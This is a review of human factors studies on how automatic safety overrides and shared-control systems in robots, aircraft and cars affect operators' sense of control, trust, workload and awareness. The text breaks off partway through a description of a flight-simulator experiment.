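The sense of agency is the feeling that one's actions cause what happens. It differs from workload, since an operator may have little to do and still feel helpless. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* links this feeling to motivation and to moral and legal responsibility. Both matter if a person must answer for what a robot does.

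The simplest way to measure operators' sense of control is to ask them how much control they felt. A less direct method is to ask them to estimate the time between a movement and its effect. People judge this interval as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Psychologists call this *intentional binding*, and they take longer estimates as a sign of a weaker sense of control.

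Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used both methods in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it around other traffic. In the least automated version, they chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The computer chose the heading in the second version, also set it in the third, and did all three steps in the fourth. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the command being engaged and a message showing whether it had worked.

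With each step of automation, people gave longer estimates of the delay and rated their own causal role lower. They pressed the same button in three of the four versions, so no longer making the decision weakened their sense of agency even when they still performed the final action. The time estimates are a limited measure, though, because automation made no significant difference to them at the shortest real delay, 750 milliseconds.

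Some automation can increase a person's sense of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people in two experiments use a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a moving bar. Participants were not told that a computer was reducing their error by a fixed percentage. At 33%, they felt more in control than when they steered alone. From 66% to 90%, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those for steering alone, and at 95% and above they felt less in control. They rated their own performance higher with every level of help than without it.

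A common explanation is that people predict the result of an action and compare it with what happens. The closer the match, the more they feel that they caused it. Good results also strengthen that feeling, which may be why unnoticed assistance raised the ratings. In the aircraft task, however, people could see that the computer was doing their work.

At the trench, the operator expects the robot to move forward and it stops, so the mismatch is about as large as it can be. An override that lasts two seconds in a ten-minute drive automates only 0.3% of it, but her commands have no effect during those two seconds, so the 90% threshold does not mean she will tolerate the override. The people in the tracking task also saw better results when the computer helped, whereas she sees only that her progress has ended, unless the robot shows her the trench.

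### An abrupt override and a gradual one

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of how an immediate override affects the sense of control. In the study, 83 people drove a simulated racing car against an opponent. Everyone drove without help for the first five minutes. For the next ten minutes, one group had a last-resort override, another had a gradual correction and the rest still had no help.

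The override did not intervene until the car was about to reach a state from which it could not recover, then replaced the driver's steering, throttle and braking with its own. At each step, the gradual system chose the command closest to the driver's that would keep the predicted safety margin at the next step to at least 70% of its current value. This is a form of the control barrier function described earlier. Both systems used the same learned estimate of danger and showed their corrections as arrows on the screen, so the main difference was how they intervened.

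The gradual system intervened for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the override, but it changed the driver's input much less on average. Drivers using the gradual system felt significantly more in control than those using the override, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of drivers without help. The override group's sense of control dropped from the first session to the second. The two systems did not differ significantly in how often cars left the track or collided.

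Frequent small corrections therefore seem to preserve the sense of control better than rarer large ones. Part of the difference may come from the override's backup manoeuvre, which the researchers had not trained to be smooth. Drivers also rated the override as less predictable than driving without help, but their answers to the two questions behind that rating barely agreed, so it is weak evidence. The study did not measure workload. Racing drivers stay near the limit on purpose, so they meet far more interventions than most remote operators would.

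*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also tested a system that limits commands near obstacles, in a smaller experiment. Ten people in virtual reality used a robot arm to pick cubes out of clutter. They tried three ways of handling obstacles, each with and without guidance toward the target. Some preferred no help, while others preferred guidance with a strict limit near obstacles. A combined score for workload, control, assistance and safety did not differ significantly between any two versions, but an experiment with ten people would probably have detected only a large difference.

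### Takeovers without danger

Other experiments tested help unrelated to danger. They can show how people react when a machine changes their commands, but not whether those people would accept the change if it kept the robot out of a trench.

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, studied people who controlled two robot arms with two handles. The analysis covered 30 people in three groups of ten. One group had no help. In another, the geometry of the task triggered help. In the third, a computer estimated people's mood from their face, pulse and arm movements, and stepped in after a full second of apparent frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. In both assisted groups, the computer took over one arm and moved it along a planned path toward an object. That arm's handle moved with it, and the operator kept control of the other arm. The computer imposed these takeovers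 and announced them with a message on the screen.

All participants put blocks in a cup, placed test tubes in a rack and dropped a block into a tube held by the other arm. Afterwards, they watched recordings of themselves and labelled their states. Focused and happy states counted as "productive", and the four states that could trigger help in the mood group counted as "adverse".

| Measure | No help | Geometry trigger | Mood trigger |
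|---|---|---|---|
| Productive states | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Neutral states | 29.9% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Adverse states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Mental workload, blocks (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Mental workload, test tubes (0–10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Overall sense of control (0–10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Share of test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Average time on test-tube task | 155 s | 134 s | 140 s |

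People in the assisted groups felt more in control but reported more mental work. Liang and colleagues attribute the extra work on the first task to learning how the assistance behaved. The mood group had a higher share of productive states almost entirely because it had fewer neutral ones, so the assistance did little to reduce bad moods.

Affect also changed during a task. People usually started neutral and then became focused, and productive states declined near the end. Adverse states peaked while people were aligning and gripping test tubes. Without help, these states fluctuated. With the geometry trigger, they rose slightly toward the end of a trial, which Liang and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about when the computer would step in. People concentrating on the camera picture missed the messages, and some minor struggles over control followed. Operators in the Toulouse experiments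 similarly missed their alerts.

Ten people per group is too few to rank these designs. If ratings within a group have a standard deviation of two points, two groups must differ by about 1.9 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. None of the gaps above is clearly larger than that. Liang and colleagues report averages and spreads but no significance tests for these comparisons. The mood detector also matched people's own labels only 26% of the time, so it is doubtful that help reliably came when people were frustrated. The study is most useful for its account of how takeovers cause trouble.

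### Whose goal the machine pursues

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of combining an operator's commands with a robot's own movements. Twenty people each tried all three, using a game controller to pick items out of a box with a robot arm.

The *intent* mode guessed the target from the operator's gaze and joystick movements. If *b*ᵢ is the estimated probability that she wants item *i*, and there are *n* items, the robot's uncertainty is

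*U* = −Σ *b*ᵢ log *b*ᵢ / log *n*.

The robot gave weight *U* to the operator's command and 1 − *U* to moving toward the likely targets. When all six items are equally likely, *U* is 1 and she has full control. If one item reaches 90% and the others share the rest equally, *U* falls to 0.27, and the robot's movement toward the likely targets gets the remaining 0.73. Control shifts gradually and returns to her if her behaviour no longer fits the robot's guess about her target.

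In the *known-target* mode, the researchers told the robot the target in advance. The operator steered alone until the arm was close, and then the robot finished the approach. The *nearby-targets* mode weighted all the items by distance. Because the items lay close together, the robot sometimes pulled toward the wrong one or gave no help near the right one.

| Average result | Intent | Known target | Nearby targets |
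|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 11.2 s | 24.7 s |
| Total joystick input | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |
| Robot did what was expected (1–7) | 6.35 | 6.35 | 2.80 |
| Effort (1–7) | 1.95 | 2.95 | 4.50 |
| Frustration (1–7) | 1.40 | 1.65 | 3.70 |

All three modes differed significantly in time and joystick input. The nearby-targets mode was rated significantly worse than the other two on all four ratings, but the intent and known-target modes did not differ significantly on any. People therefore felt about equally in control whether the robot did much of the steering or only the last part, as long as it went where they wanted. They felt least in control in the nearby-targets mode, which required the most steering from them.

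None of the modes reacted to danger. Like the nearby-targets mode, an override moves the robot against the operator's immediate wish, but it also serves a goal she shares, keeping the robot undamaged. How frustrating she finds it may depend on whether she can see that this is its purpose.

### A light that said when to act

A simple signal can make a machine's intended actions easier to follow. In *From Novice to Skilled*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023) had 29 people, most of them with little flying experience, land a drone on platforms and photograph others. An assistant inferred what the pilot wanted to do and averaged its command with the pilot's. Each person flew with the assistant alone, with the assistant plus red and green lights on the drone, and with the assistant plus an augmented-reality headset that showed the drone's height and direction.

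The researchers did not explain the lights, but pilots soon worked out that green meant they were in a good position to land or take the picture. With the lights, they reported significantly lower mental demand and effort than with the assistant alone. They also understood better what the assistant was guiding them to do, rating their understanding 3.38 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.45 without the lights. Photography took about a fifth less time, while success rates stayed at about 96%. However, on a mission where the assistant was slow to show green, some pilots hovered over the platform and waited when they might otherwise have tried to land.

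A separate safety system did override the pilots. If a pilot's actions seemed unsafe, it flashed lights on the drone's arms and pushed the drone back toward the middle of the arena. This happened 119 times in 522 assisted missions, often because pilots had lost track of which way the drone was facing. All three versions included the safety system, and Backman and colleagues did not measure workload after a push, so the benefit of the assistant's lights is evidence about signals, not overrides. A green light would also be of little use to a pilot after a push, who needs to know which way the drone is facing. Nearly half the pilots said this information was what they liked best about the headset.

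## Trust and later use of the system

An override lasts a few seconds, but it can change how the operator uses the robot for weeks afterward. After the stop at the trench, she chooses how fast to approach the next edge and whether to leave the safety function on. Both choices depend on how much she trusts the danger test, and each override gives her new evidence of how reliable the test is.

### How one override changes trust

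After an override, the operator will want to know whether the robot needed to stop, why it stopped, and whether she could have prevented the stop. The first question is often the hardest, because a successful override prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed. If the robot stops once for a trench and once for a puddle, and the camera shows level ground both times, the operator can't tell from the image which stop was necessary.

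A correct stop can lower the operator's trust in the robot if she cannot see the hazard. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the robot has a good danger test, with 80% of its stops warranted, or a poor one, with 20% warranted. The robot then stops for a trench that her camera does not show. If she assumes the camera would show any real hazard, she counts the stop as false, and her confidence that the test is good falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. After another stop like this, it falls to 6%.

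If the operator knew that the camera misses half of all real hazards, the first stop would lower her belief only to 40%. If she tilted the camera down and saw the hole, her belief would rise to 80%. Few operators make such calculations, but the same correct stop can plausibly raise or lower her trust, depending on what she can check and how well she knows the limits of her view.

*EMMI* (2022), which describes a project on trust in automated driving, cites studies in which people trusted automation more when they could overrule it, whether or not they ever did. It also warns that overruling it can be dangerous when the driver has lost track of the situation. Some people dislike losing control. The title of *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), an online study of trust in automated cars, quotes one of them.

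### A refusal with a reason

People may well prefer a robot that refuses a dangerous command, at least when they know the danger is real. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, asked volunteers from two US Navy research centres to read about two warehouse robots. Both robots first carried out an ordinary command. A remote worker then told each to put a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One replied "Okay" and did it, while the other refused and said that doing so would break safety regulations.

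Of the 60 volunteers, 55 passed enough attention checks to be included. Each rated both robots, and half rated the obedient one first. The robot that refused scored significantly higher on every overall measure.

| Average rating | Obedient robot | Robot that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance (0–5) | 3.62 | 4.27 |
| Trust in its morals (0–5) | 3.46 | 4.26 |
| Willingness to rely on it (1–7) | 2.86 | 4.38 |
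| Trust Perception Scale (11 points) | 8.63 | 9.63 |
| "Trustworthy", as a single question (0–5) | 2.84 | 3.75 |

The robot that refused scored lower on following directions and slightly lower, by 0.76 points, on being predictable. The difference in predictability could be due to chance in a group this size, though the same researchers had found a similar one in an earlier study. People's willingness to rely on the robot that refused was only a little above the middle of the scale. They wanted a good way to monitor its decisions as much as they did the obedient robot's.

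These results don't transfer easily to the operator at the trench. The readers knew the exit was there because they had read about it in the story, and they could reread it while they answered. They had no task of their own to finish and lost nothing when the robot refused. The robot also declined before it had started to move, which is gentler than stopping while someone is operating it.

No robot in the experiment refused without giving a reason, so the results can't separate the effect of refusing from that of giving a reason. The largest single difference, 4.16 points, was on whether the robot provides appropriate information, which suggests that the reason accounted for much of the effect. The experiment also included no mistaken refusals. Briggs and Wasylyshyn expect that those could bring trust below the level for a robot that always obeys, and they were collecting data on this.

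Other researchers have turned ratings of this kind into a simulation. In *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark trains software to choose between obeying, refusing in several styles, asking a question and proposing an alternative. The trust in this benchmark is simulated. No person reacts to the software while it trains or takes the test. After each step, the program updates a number *T*:

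new *T* = (1 − *λ*)*T* + *s* − *v* + *e*.

Here *λ* is the rate at which trust fades, *s* is a gain after a safe outcome, *v* is a loss after a safety violation, and *e* is a gain when the software explains a refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai fitted the gains and losses to people's ratings of written scenes and then kept them fixed. They report that explained refusals help sustain trust, but the formula partly guarantees this because *e* is the same whether or not the refusal was necessary. The benchmark is useful for comparing training methods under fixed assumptions, but it can't show how a real operator would feel about repeated false stops in a day.

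### Fighter pilots and the automatic pull-up

The best field evidence on trust in a real override comes from Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter aircraft up just before it would hit the ground. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an air-safety investigators' society, pilots fiercely resisted the system even though it could save their lives. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what made them trust or distrust it.

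These pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. Its developers had measured what pilots regard as a false alarm by having them fly toward terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The system has to act within the *nuisance budget*, which is the time between the point where a pilot would no longer call a recovery unnecessary and the last point where the hardest possible pull-up still clears the ground.

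The same method would work for the robot at the trench. If experienced operators usually brake 2 m from an edge and the robot needs 1.4 m to stop, the system has 0.6 m in which to intervene, or 0.3 seconds at 2 m/s. An override at 1.8 m would be within that range and still leave enough room to stop on loose gravel. An override at 5 m would be safer in theory, but operators would consider it a false alarm nearly every time.

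The test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work and because its manoeuvre was familiar. It levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, as they had learned to do in training. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight, move together as the aircraft nears the point of activation, so a pilot watching them can tell that an override is coming.

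These interviews did not include trust scores, and test pilots know a system far better than most of its users. In the early years, most F-16 pilots had never experienced an activation, so they had to judge the system from training and what others told them. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year study of how operational pilots' trust develops. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported on interviews from the study's first year.

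A later study, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (Richardson, Truong and Choi, 2019), analysed survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Pilots' use of the system was strongly related to how useful they found it, while ease of use was only moderately related to perceived usefulness. The survey can't show whether use or perceived usefulness came first, since pilots who leave the system on also have more chances to find it useful.

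Pilots can now draw on a record of more saves than the four confirmed in the ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also includes video of a save from the pilot's display. Video like this lets other pilots check for themselves that an override was correct, which the operator at the trench cannot do.

### Drivers and the guardian angel

Drivers readily accept an override that prevents a crash they can see coming. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018) put 24 people in a driving simulator at Bosch. On one route, a police car sped across a junction just as the driver pulled out, and the system braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, the driver was busy with a phone and missed a sign, so the system braked hard and made the turn. When the system acted, half the drivers heard beeps and half heard a spoken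 explanation.

After the police car, 23 of the 24 said they would want such a system in their own car. The exception had heard only the beeps, believed he had the situation under control and felt accused of a mistake when they sounded. After the missed turn, only about half wanted the system.

The drivers' general views were much more guarded. Asked in a questionnaire about handing over control in critical situations, eight were willing, ten said it depended and six preferred to drive without automation. Fourteen said they would stop using such a system if it behaved erratically, and only two said they would keep using it. These answers are the drivers' predictions of their own behaviour, but they suggest that one false override could undo the goodwill from a correct one.

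Drivers responded better to the spoken explanation than to the beeps, especially after the missed turn. Eight of the 12 who heard beeps there disliked them because they couldn't tell what the car was doing, compared with two of the 12 who heard speech. Workload scores did not differ significantly. Speech didn't always convince drivers, and one who thought he had been in control told the car that it was lying.

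Camera recordings showed that most drivers kept pressing the accelerator while the system avoided the police car, although some let go when they heard the explanation. Those who let go then waited longer before driving on, and one asked whether he was allowed to. The explanation had included the reason for the override but no information about the return of control.

The participants were Bosch employees and people from a nearby university. Nearly all were keen on technology, and the experimenter had told them beforehand that the car could intervene. In one study from a follow-up dissertation, *Guardian angel* (2022), people played the part of the automation and decided when to take control away from a simulated driver. This change of perspective was meant to stop them overrating their own driving. A final simulator study used the situations they had picked out. Acceptance was again high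 in dangerous situations. In harmless ones, it was related to how aggressively people drive, and the system could seem overprotective.

### Disuse

An operator who trusts an override too little can switch it off, as some F-16 pilots did in the early years when unneeded pull-ups annoyed them. If a system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, switching it off for a random quarter of flight time lowers that to 73.5%. But pilots are more likely to switch it off for low flying, because that is when it activates. If low flying makes up a tenth of flight time but half of the crash risk, switching the system off for that tenth lowers the share of crashes prevented to 49%.

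Disuse can occur even when the override has no off switch, because operators can learn what triggers it and work around it, like those who hid a valve from the robot's camera to delay its takeover. The driver at the trench might approach every edge at an angle the range sensor covers badly. This is worse than switching the function off, because the log will show it as active and supervisors will think it is protecting the robot.

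Railway signallers work around automation in a milder way. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced signallers at four British centres for 90 minutes each and asked them how much they trusted the software that sets routes for trains. The software does not show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off, but they often set a route themselves before it can act, or block it from part of the track, and Balfe and colleagues count this as disuse.

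Laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most for trust, but among these signallers the strongest factor was understanding the software. This is probably because safety-critical equipment has to be very reliable before anyone installs it, so reliability explains little of the difference in trust between users. The signallers were supervising software that didn't block their commands, but an operator who has been overridden has at least as much reason to want to know what the machine will do next.

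### Over-reliance

The opposite error is to take more risk because the system is expected to prevent a crash. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The chevrons help pilots anticipate an override, but they also show how much closer to the ground a pilot can go, which could make this easier and may tempt pilots to fly right up to the point of override. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a possibility and don't report that any pilot did it.

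The more crashes a system prevents, the more extra risk operators must take to cancel its benefit. If it prevents a share *c* of crashes and operators get into danger *m* times as often as they did without it, they crash *m*(1 − *c*) times as often. With a system that prevents 98% of crashes, they would have to get into danger 50 times as often to lose the whole benefit, while with one that prevents 50%, twice as often is enough. Over-reliance is thus most harmful with mediocre systems, and operators may not know how good their system is. Many drivers in the Japanese simulator experiments overestimated what their systems could detect.

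Habits can change within weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, from the insurers' institute IIHS, followed 29 drivers for four weeks with a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when they used the system than when they drove manually, though the pattern differed between the three groups. This system drove continuously and did not override the driver. Operators have far more opportunity to form such a habit with a robot that stops at every edge on a building site than with an emergency override they experience once a year.

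False overrides make operators more likely to stop using the system, and a long run of correct ones makes them more likely to rely on it too much. Making the danger test more accurate solves only the first problem. An operator who has seen the robot stop safely 200 times on firm ground will expect it to stop on loose gravel too, where it may slide over the edge.

### Watching robots work alone

Operators can also revise their trust by seeing what happens when they don't intervene. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 search missions modelled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots that explore caves, tunnels and underground buildings. Four were earlier runs analysed afterwards. In the other 12, two expert operators each ran three missions in which they could direct a team of robots, and three in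 which the robots explored on their own and the operator only confirmed the objects the robots found.

The robots found 90 of 96 hidden objects with the operators' help and 81 alone. In interviews after the solo missions, the operators considered the robots more competent, trusted them more and said they would intervene less in future. One concluded it was best to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The robots' behaviour was not always understandable even when they did well, as they sometimes took routes that looked wrong but still covered the ground in time.

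This study had only two operators and no trust questionnaire, so it is closer to a case study than a measurement of trust. More trust was also not always warranted. In one solo mission, the robots could not get past a narrow gap and found seven objects, whereas they and the same operator had found 14 together on that course. The robots never overrode an operator, so the rise in trust concerns their ability to explore rather than their right to refuse a command.

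The method could still help with overrides, because watching showed the operators an alternative to their own decisions. An override normally keeps the operator from seeing what would have happened without it. A training simulator could show this by replaying a stop with the override switched off, so that the operator sees the robot go into the trench or roll harmlessly through the puddle.

### Explaining before, during or after

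The system can explain an override before, during or after it, but the time available limits what the explanation can contain. Of the 24 drivers in Maurer and colleagues' study, 23 wanted advance warning. The police car left no time for one, and even when there is time, a warning about every danger the driver has already seen would soon become annoying.

When an override has to happen within seconds, most of the explanation has to come earlier, in training. The operator can learn what the danger test measures, what it misses and how she will get control back. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which people kept trusting and using imperfect automation after being told why it might make mistakes. An always-on display, like the pilots' chevrons, can then show how close the next override is without a separate message.

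The robot at the trench stops 1.2 seconds after detecting the edge. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, it could say three words to the operator during the override. "No ground ahead" would fit, and would tell the operator more than a beep. The fuller message suggested earlier, with the sensor reading and instructions for regaining control, would take more than six seconds.

Short messages on the screen have some experimental support. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a joystick to move objects with a robot arm that guessed their target and blended its own movements with theirs. The arm either gave no information about its guess or did one of four things: marked the most likely object on a screen, marked every candidate on the screen with a confidence score, named the most likely object aloud, or read out the leading candidates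 with their scores.

With all four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's real target more of the time and changed less often. Trust rose significantly only with the display that marked a single object, and only in the more cluttered of two tasks, where it went from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. In the simpler task, the same display raised trust nearly as much, from 4.40 to 5.28, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results don't establish that the display raises trust only in cluttered tasks.

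Preferences depended on the task. About half of the participants chose the display with all the scores for the simple task, and about half chose the single mark for the cluttered one. Hardly anyone wanted the long spoken version, which one participant found too distracting to work with. The arm was helping people rather than protecting them from danger, but an operator whose robot has just stopped has even less attention for a list of probabilities.

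The system can wait to explain an override fully until the machine is safe, which for an aircraft may mean flying level again. A late explanation can't prevent the surprise, but it can correct the operator's judgement of whether the override was needed, especially if it includes something she can check. It can also help when the override was a false alarm. If the range reading and the video together show her that the robot stopped for a puddle, she can be more sceptical of its stops on wet ground and keep trusting it on dry ground.

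## Experiments that measured the operator and the mission together

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment on remotely driven robots or drones. It would send operators toward the same hidden trenches twice, once with a robot that stops at once and once with a robot that warns or asks first. It would measure the operators' awareness, workload and trust, as well as how long they took and how many robots they lost.

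### How close the direct comparisons come

Research on intelligent disobedience has so far produced games, simulations and ratings of written scenes. Hornig and Mirsky suggest using their game to study how people react when a machine deliberately overrides them, but leave those studies to future work. Kuzmenko and Shvai had 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24, read short scenes in which a robot obeyed an unsafe command, refused out of concern for people's safety, or refused and proposed something safer. The readers rated the robot on measures including trust, blame and perceived risk. They did not operate a robot or carry out a mission. Briggs and Wasylyshyn, who also used written scenes, say there is little evidence on disobedience and trust.

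The simulated underwater task described at the start is closer to immediate override. People in that task preferred a robot that offered a choice to one that simply corrected them. But the robot responded to errors in general, so the task doesn't show what people want when there is no time to choose.

Driving simulators provide the only direct comparisons in which the machine responded to danger. The closest are the racing study by Oh and colleagues and the lane-change study by Muslim and Itoh, in which drivers rated the gentler design better than the override. However, the racing study's gradual correction included no warning or question, so only its strength was graded. Muslim and Itoh's adaptive system did warn drivers, but they could see around them through a windscreen and mirrors. An operator with one camera is less likely to use a warning well or to understand an override afterwards.

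For fuller measurements of the operator, one has to turn to experiments in which the machine took control for some other reason.

### Imposed and agreed takeovers among Army aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compares imposed and agreed takeovers in the most detail. The 24 participants were US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. A computer took tasks away from them when it predicted that they were overloaded, not when it detected danger, and nothing in the experiment could crash.

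The aviators sat at a desktop simulator and did four tasks at once. They pressed a button whenever a warning light came on, followed spoken instructions to tune radios, used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target, and pumped fuel to keep two tanks at a set level. The computer could run any of these tasks. It was set to score 85% on the joystick task and about 80% on each of the others.

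The program had a workload score for each of the 192 possible combinations of task states, so it could estimate the aviator's load at any moment. It also had information about upcoming events in the scenario, so it could predict the load five seconds ahead. When the load rose above an upper limit, it picked the task whose removal would help most. When the load fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back. The program made the change itself if takeovers were imposed, but if they had to be agreed, it only coloured a switch red or green, and the aviator decided whether to use it.

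Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The transparent version had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the two limits, and it let the aviator adjust some of the program's decisions. The opaque version had only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes with each of the four combinations, in varied order.

The imposed version took over without asking the operator first. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) explain in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that a forced takeover in this software also stops the operator from taking the task back until the system allows it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of asking first from the effect of being able to undo the change. An override that the operator can cancel might have done better than these takeovers.

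| Average result | Opaque, imposed | Opaque, agreed | Transparent, imposed | Transparent, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel task score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Joystick task score | 79.0 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Perception (SAGAT, 0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
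| Projection (SAGAT, 0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |

Vogl and colleagues combined the measures of each kind and tested whether the designs differed overall. They report effects as η², roughly the share of variation that a design difference explains after stable differences between people are removed. Whether takeovers were imposed or agreed had a large effect on awareness (η² = .58), a smaller effect on trust (.34), and no significant effect on workload (.07).

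The awareness result comes mainly from comprehension, which rose from an average of 0.64 with imposed takeovers to 0.84 with agreed ones. Perception fell from 0.64 to 0.56. Aviators who made the decision themselves understood the situation better but noticed slightly less of the detail. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated during the previous round, so some of the gain may come from aviators remembering their own actions. The gain is still relevant to overrides, because an operator whose robot has stopped needs to know what the machine has taken over.

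Of the four task scores, only the radio score differed significantly between imposed and agreed takeovers. It was 44 with imposed takeovers and 69 with agreed ones. The aviators had to reach 60 on every task in training before they could take part, so imposed takeovers pulled them well below a level they had already reached. A likely reason is that a radio instruction has three parts and takes several seconds to hear. If the computer takes the task or gives it back halfway through, the aviator may have missed the first part. The joystick task doesn't depend on earlier information, since anyone who gets it back can see at once where the circle is.

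The evidence on trust is weaker than the effect size suggests, because only one individual measure of trust differed significantly. While the computer ran the fuel task, the aviators spent about 26% of their viewing time on that task with imposed takeovers and 13% with agreed ones. Their answers to the trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as distrust, but an aviator who may get the fuel task back at any moment, without being asked, has good reason to watch the tanks.

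### Did the transparent display add to the load?

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the transparent display raised workload (η² = .35) and reduced awareness (η² = .29), and they recommend opaque displays for demanding phases of flight. Their averages don't clearly support either conclusion. The significant differences in workload favour the transparent display. The aviators' multitasking efficiency was 0.80 with it and 0.63 with the opaque one, and they did slightly better on the warning lights. NASA-TLX scores were nearly the same. The awareness results are mixed. With the transparent display, projection was much better (0.63 against 0.29) but comprehension was worse (0.70 against 0.78). The aviators also looked back at the joystick and fuel tasks less often with the transparent display, which Vogl and colleagues count as a sign of lower awareness.

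The statistical method may explain the mismatch. Before testing for differences, Vogl and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace many related measures with a few combined ones. The sign of a combined measure is arbitrary, so a strong difference between displays doesn't by itself show which display was better. They had also reversed the sign of the task scores so that higher numbers meant higher workload, which makes it easy to mistake a good result for a bad one.

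Hiding explanations from operators on this evidence would be unwise. Ruan and colleagues found that extra on-screen information about the robot's surroundings lowered perceived workload. The Army study's comparison of takeovers is more reliable, because its averages and conclusions agree on comprehension, the radio task and monitoring.

The two factors also interacted. For workload, the interaction was significant overall (η² = .29) but not for any single measure. For awareness (η² = .24), the interaction appears in the comprehension and projection scores. Agreed takeovers raised comprehension by 0.15 with the opaque display and by 0.25 with the transparent one. They raised projection by 0.15 with the opaque display but lowered it by 0.18 with the transparent one. Perhaps aviators who had both a panel to read and a decision to make looked ahead less. The interaction was not significant for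 trust.

Vogl and colleagues would reserve imposed takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear justification and a fast way for the operator to regain control. That seems sensible, but their experiment had no emergencies. An aviator who ignored a coloured switch lost a few points at most and could take as long as he liked to decide, whereas the operator at the trench would have a second or two.

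Operators may tolerate a sudden change of control well when they make it themselves. *SAPS* (2026) compared ways of combining a person's commands with those of a trained AI model to move a robot arm. In one version, the person could take over completely, and in another, the arm always followed an equal mix of the two. On a real arm, takeover succeeded in 77.4% of attempts and the mix in 64.3%. Compared with steering the arm alone, takeover lowered NASA-TLX workload scores by 17.6 points and the mix by 15.3. In simulation, takeover lowered them by 16.8 points, while the mix raised them by 4.1, probably because one task required long movements against the model's own direction. In an override, the machine takes control from the person, so these figures don't predict how people would respond to one. They do suggest that imposed takeovers burden operators less because they are abrupt than because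 operators have no say in them.

### An AI pilot that steered around danger

A flight-simulator experiment at Georgia Tech in the United States tested a machine that did respond to danger. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues analysed data from 27 people, 22 of whom had no flying experience. Each sat in a mock cabin and classified ships off a coast while an AI pilot flew the aircraft. The aircraft took damage whenever it entered the weapon zone around an enemy ship.

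The participants flew with four versions of the AI pilot, each at two levels of difficulty. The easy level had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the hard level had 20 ships moving at 15 knots. All four versions followed a search pattern by default, but they responded differently when the participant clicked on the map to send the aircraft somewhere else:

- The *waypoint* pilot went there at once, through weapon zones if they were in the way.
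- The *collaborative* pilot treated the click as a request. If it could not comply, it showed an alert and carried on with its pattern.
- The *collision-avoidance* pilot went there but steered around weapon zones, and it marked its planned route with green dots.
- The *search-optimisation* pilot went there too. It could also suggest a better search pattern, which the participant could accept or reject.

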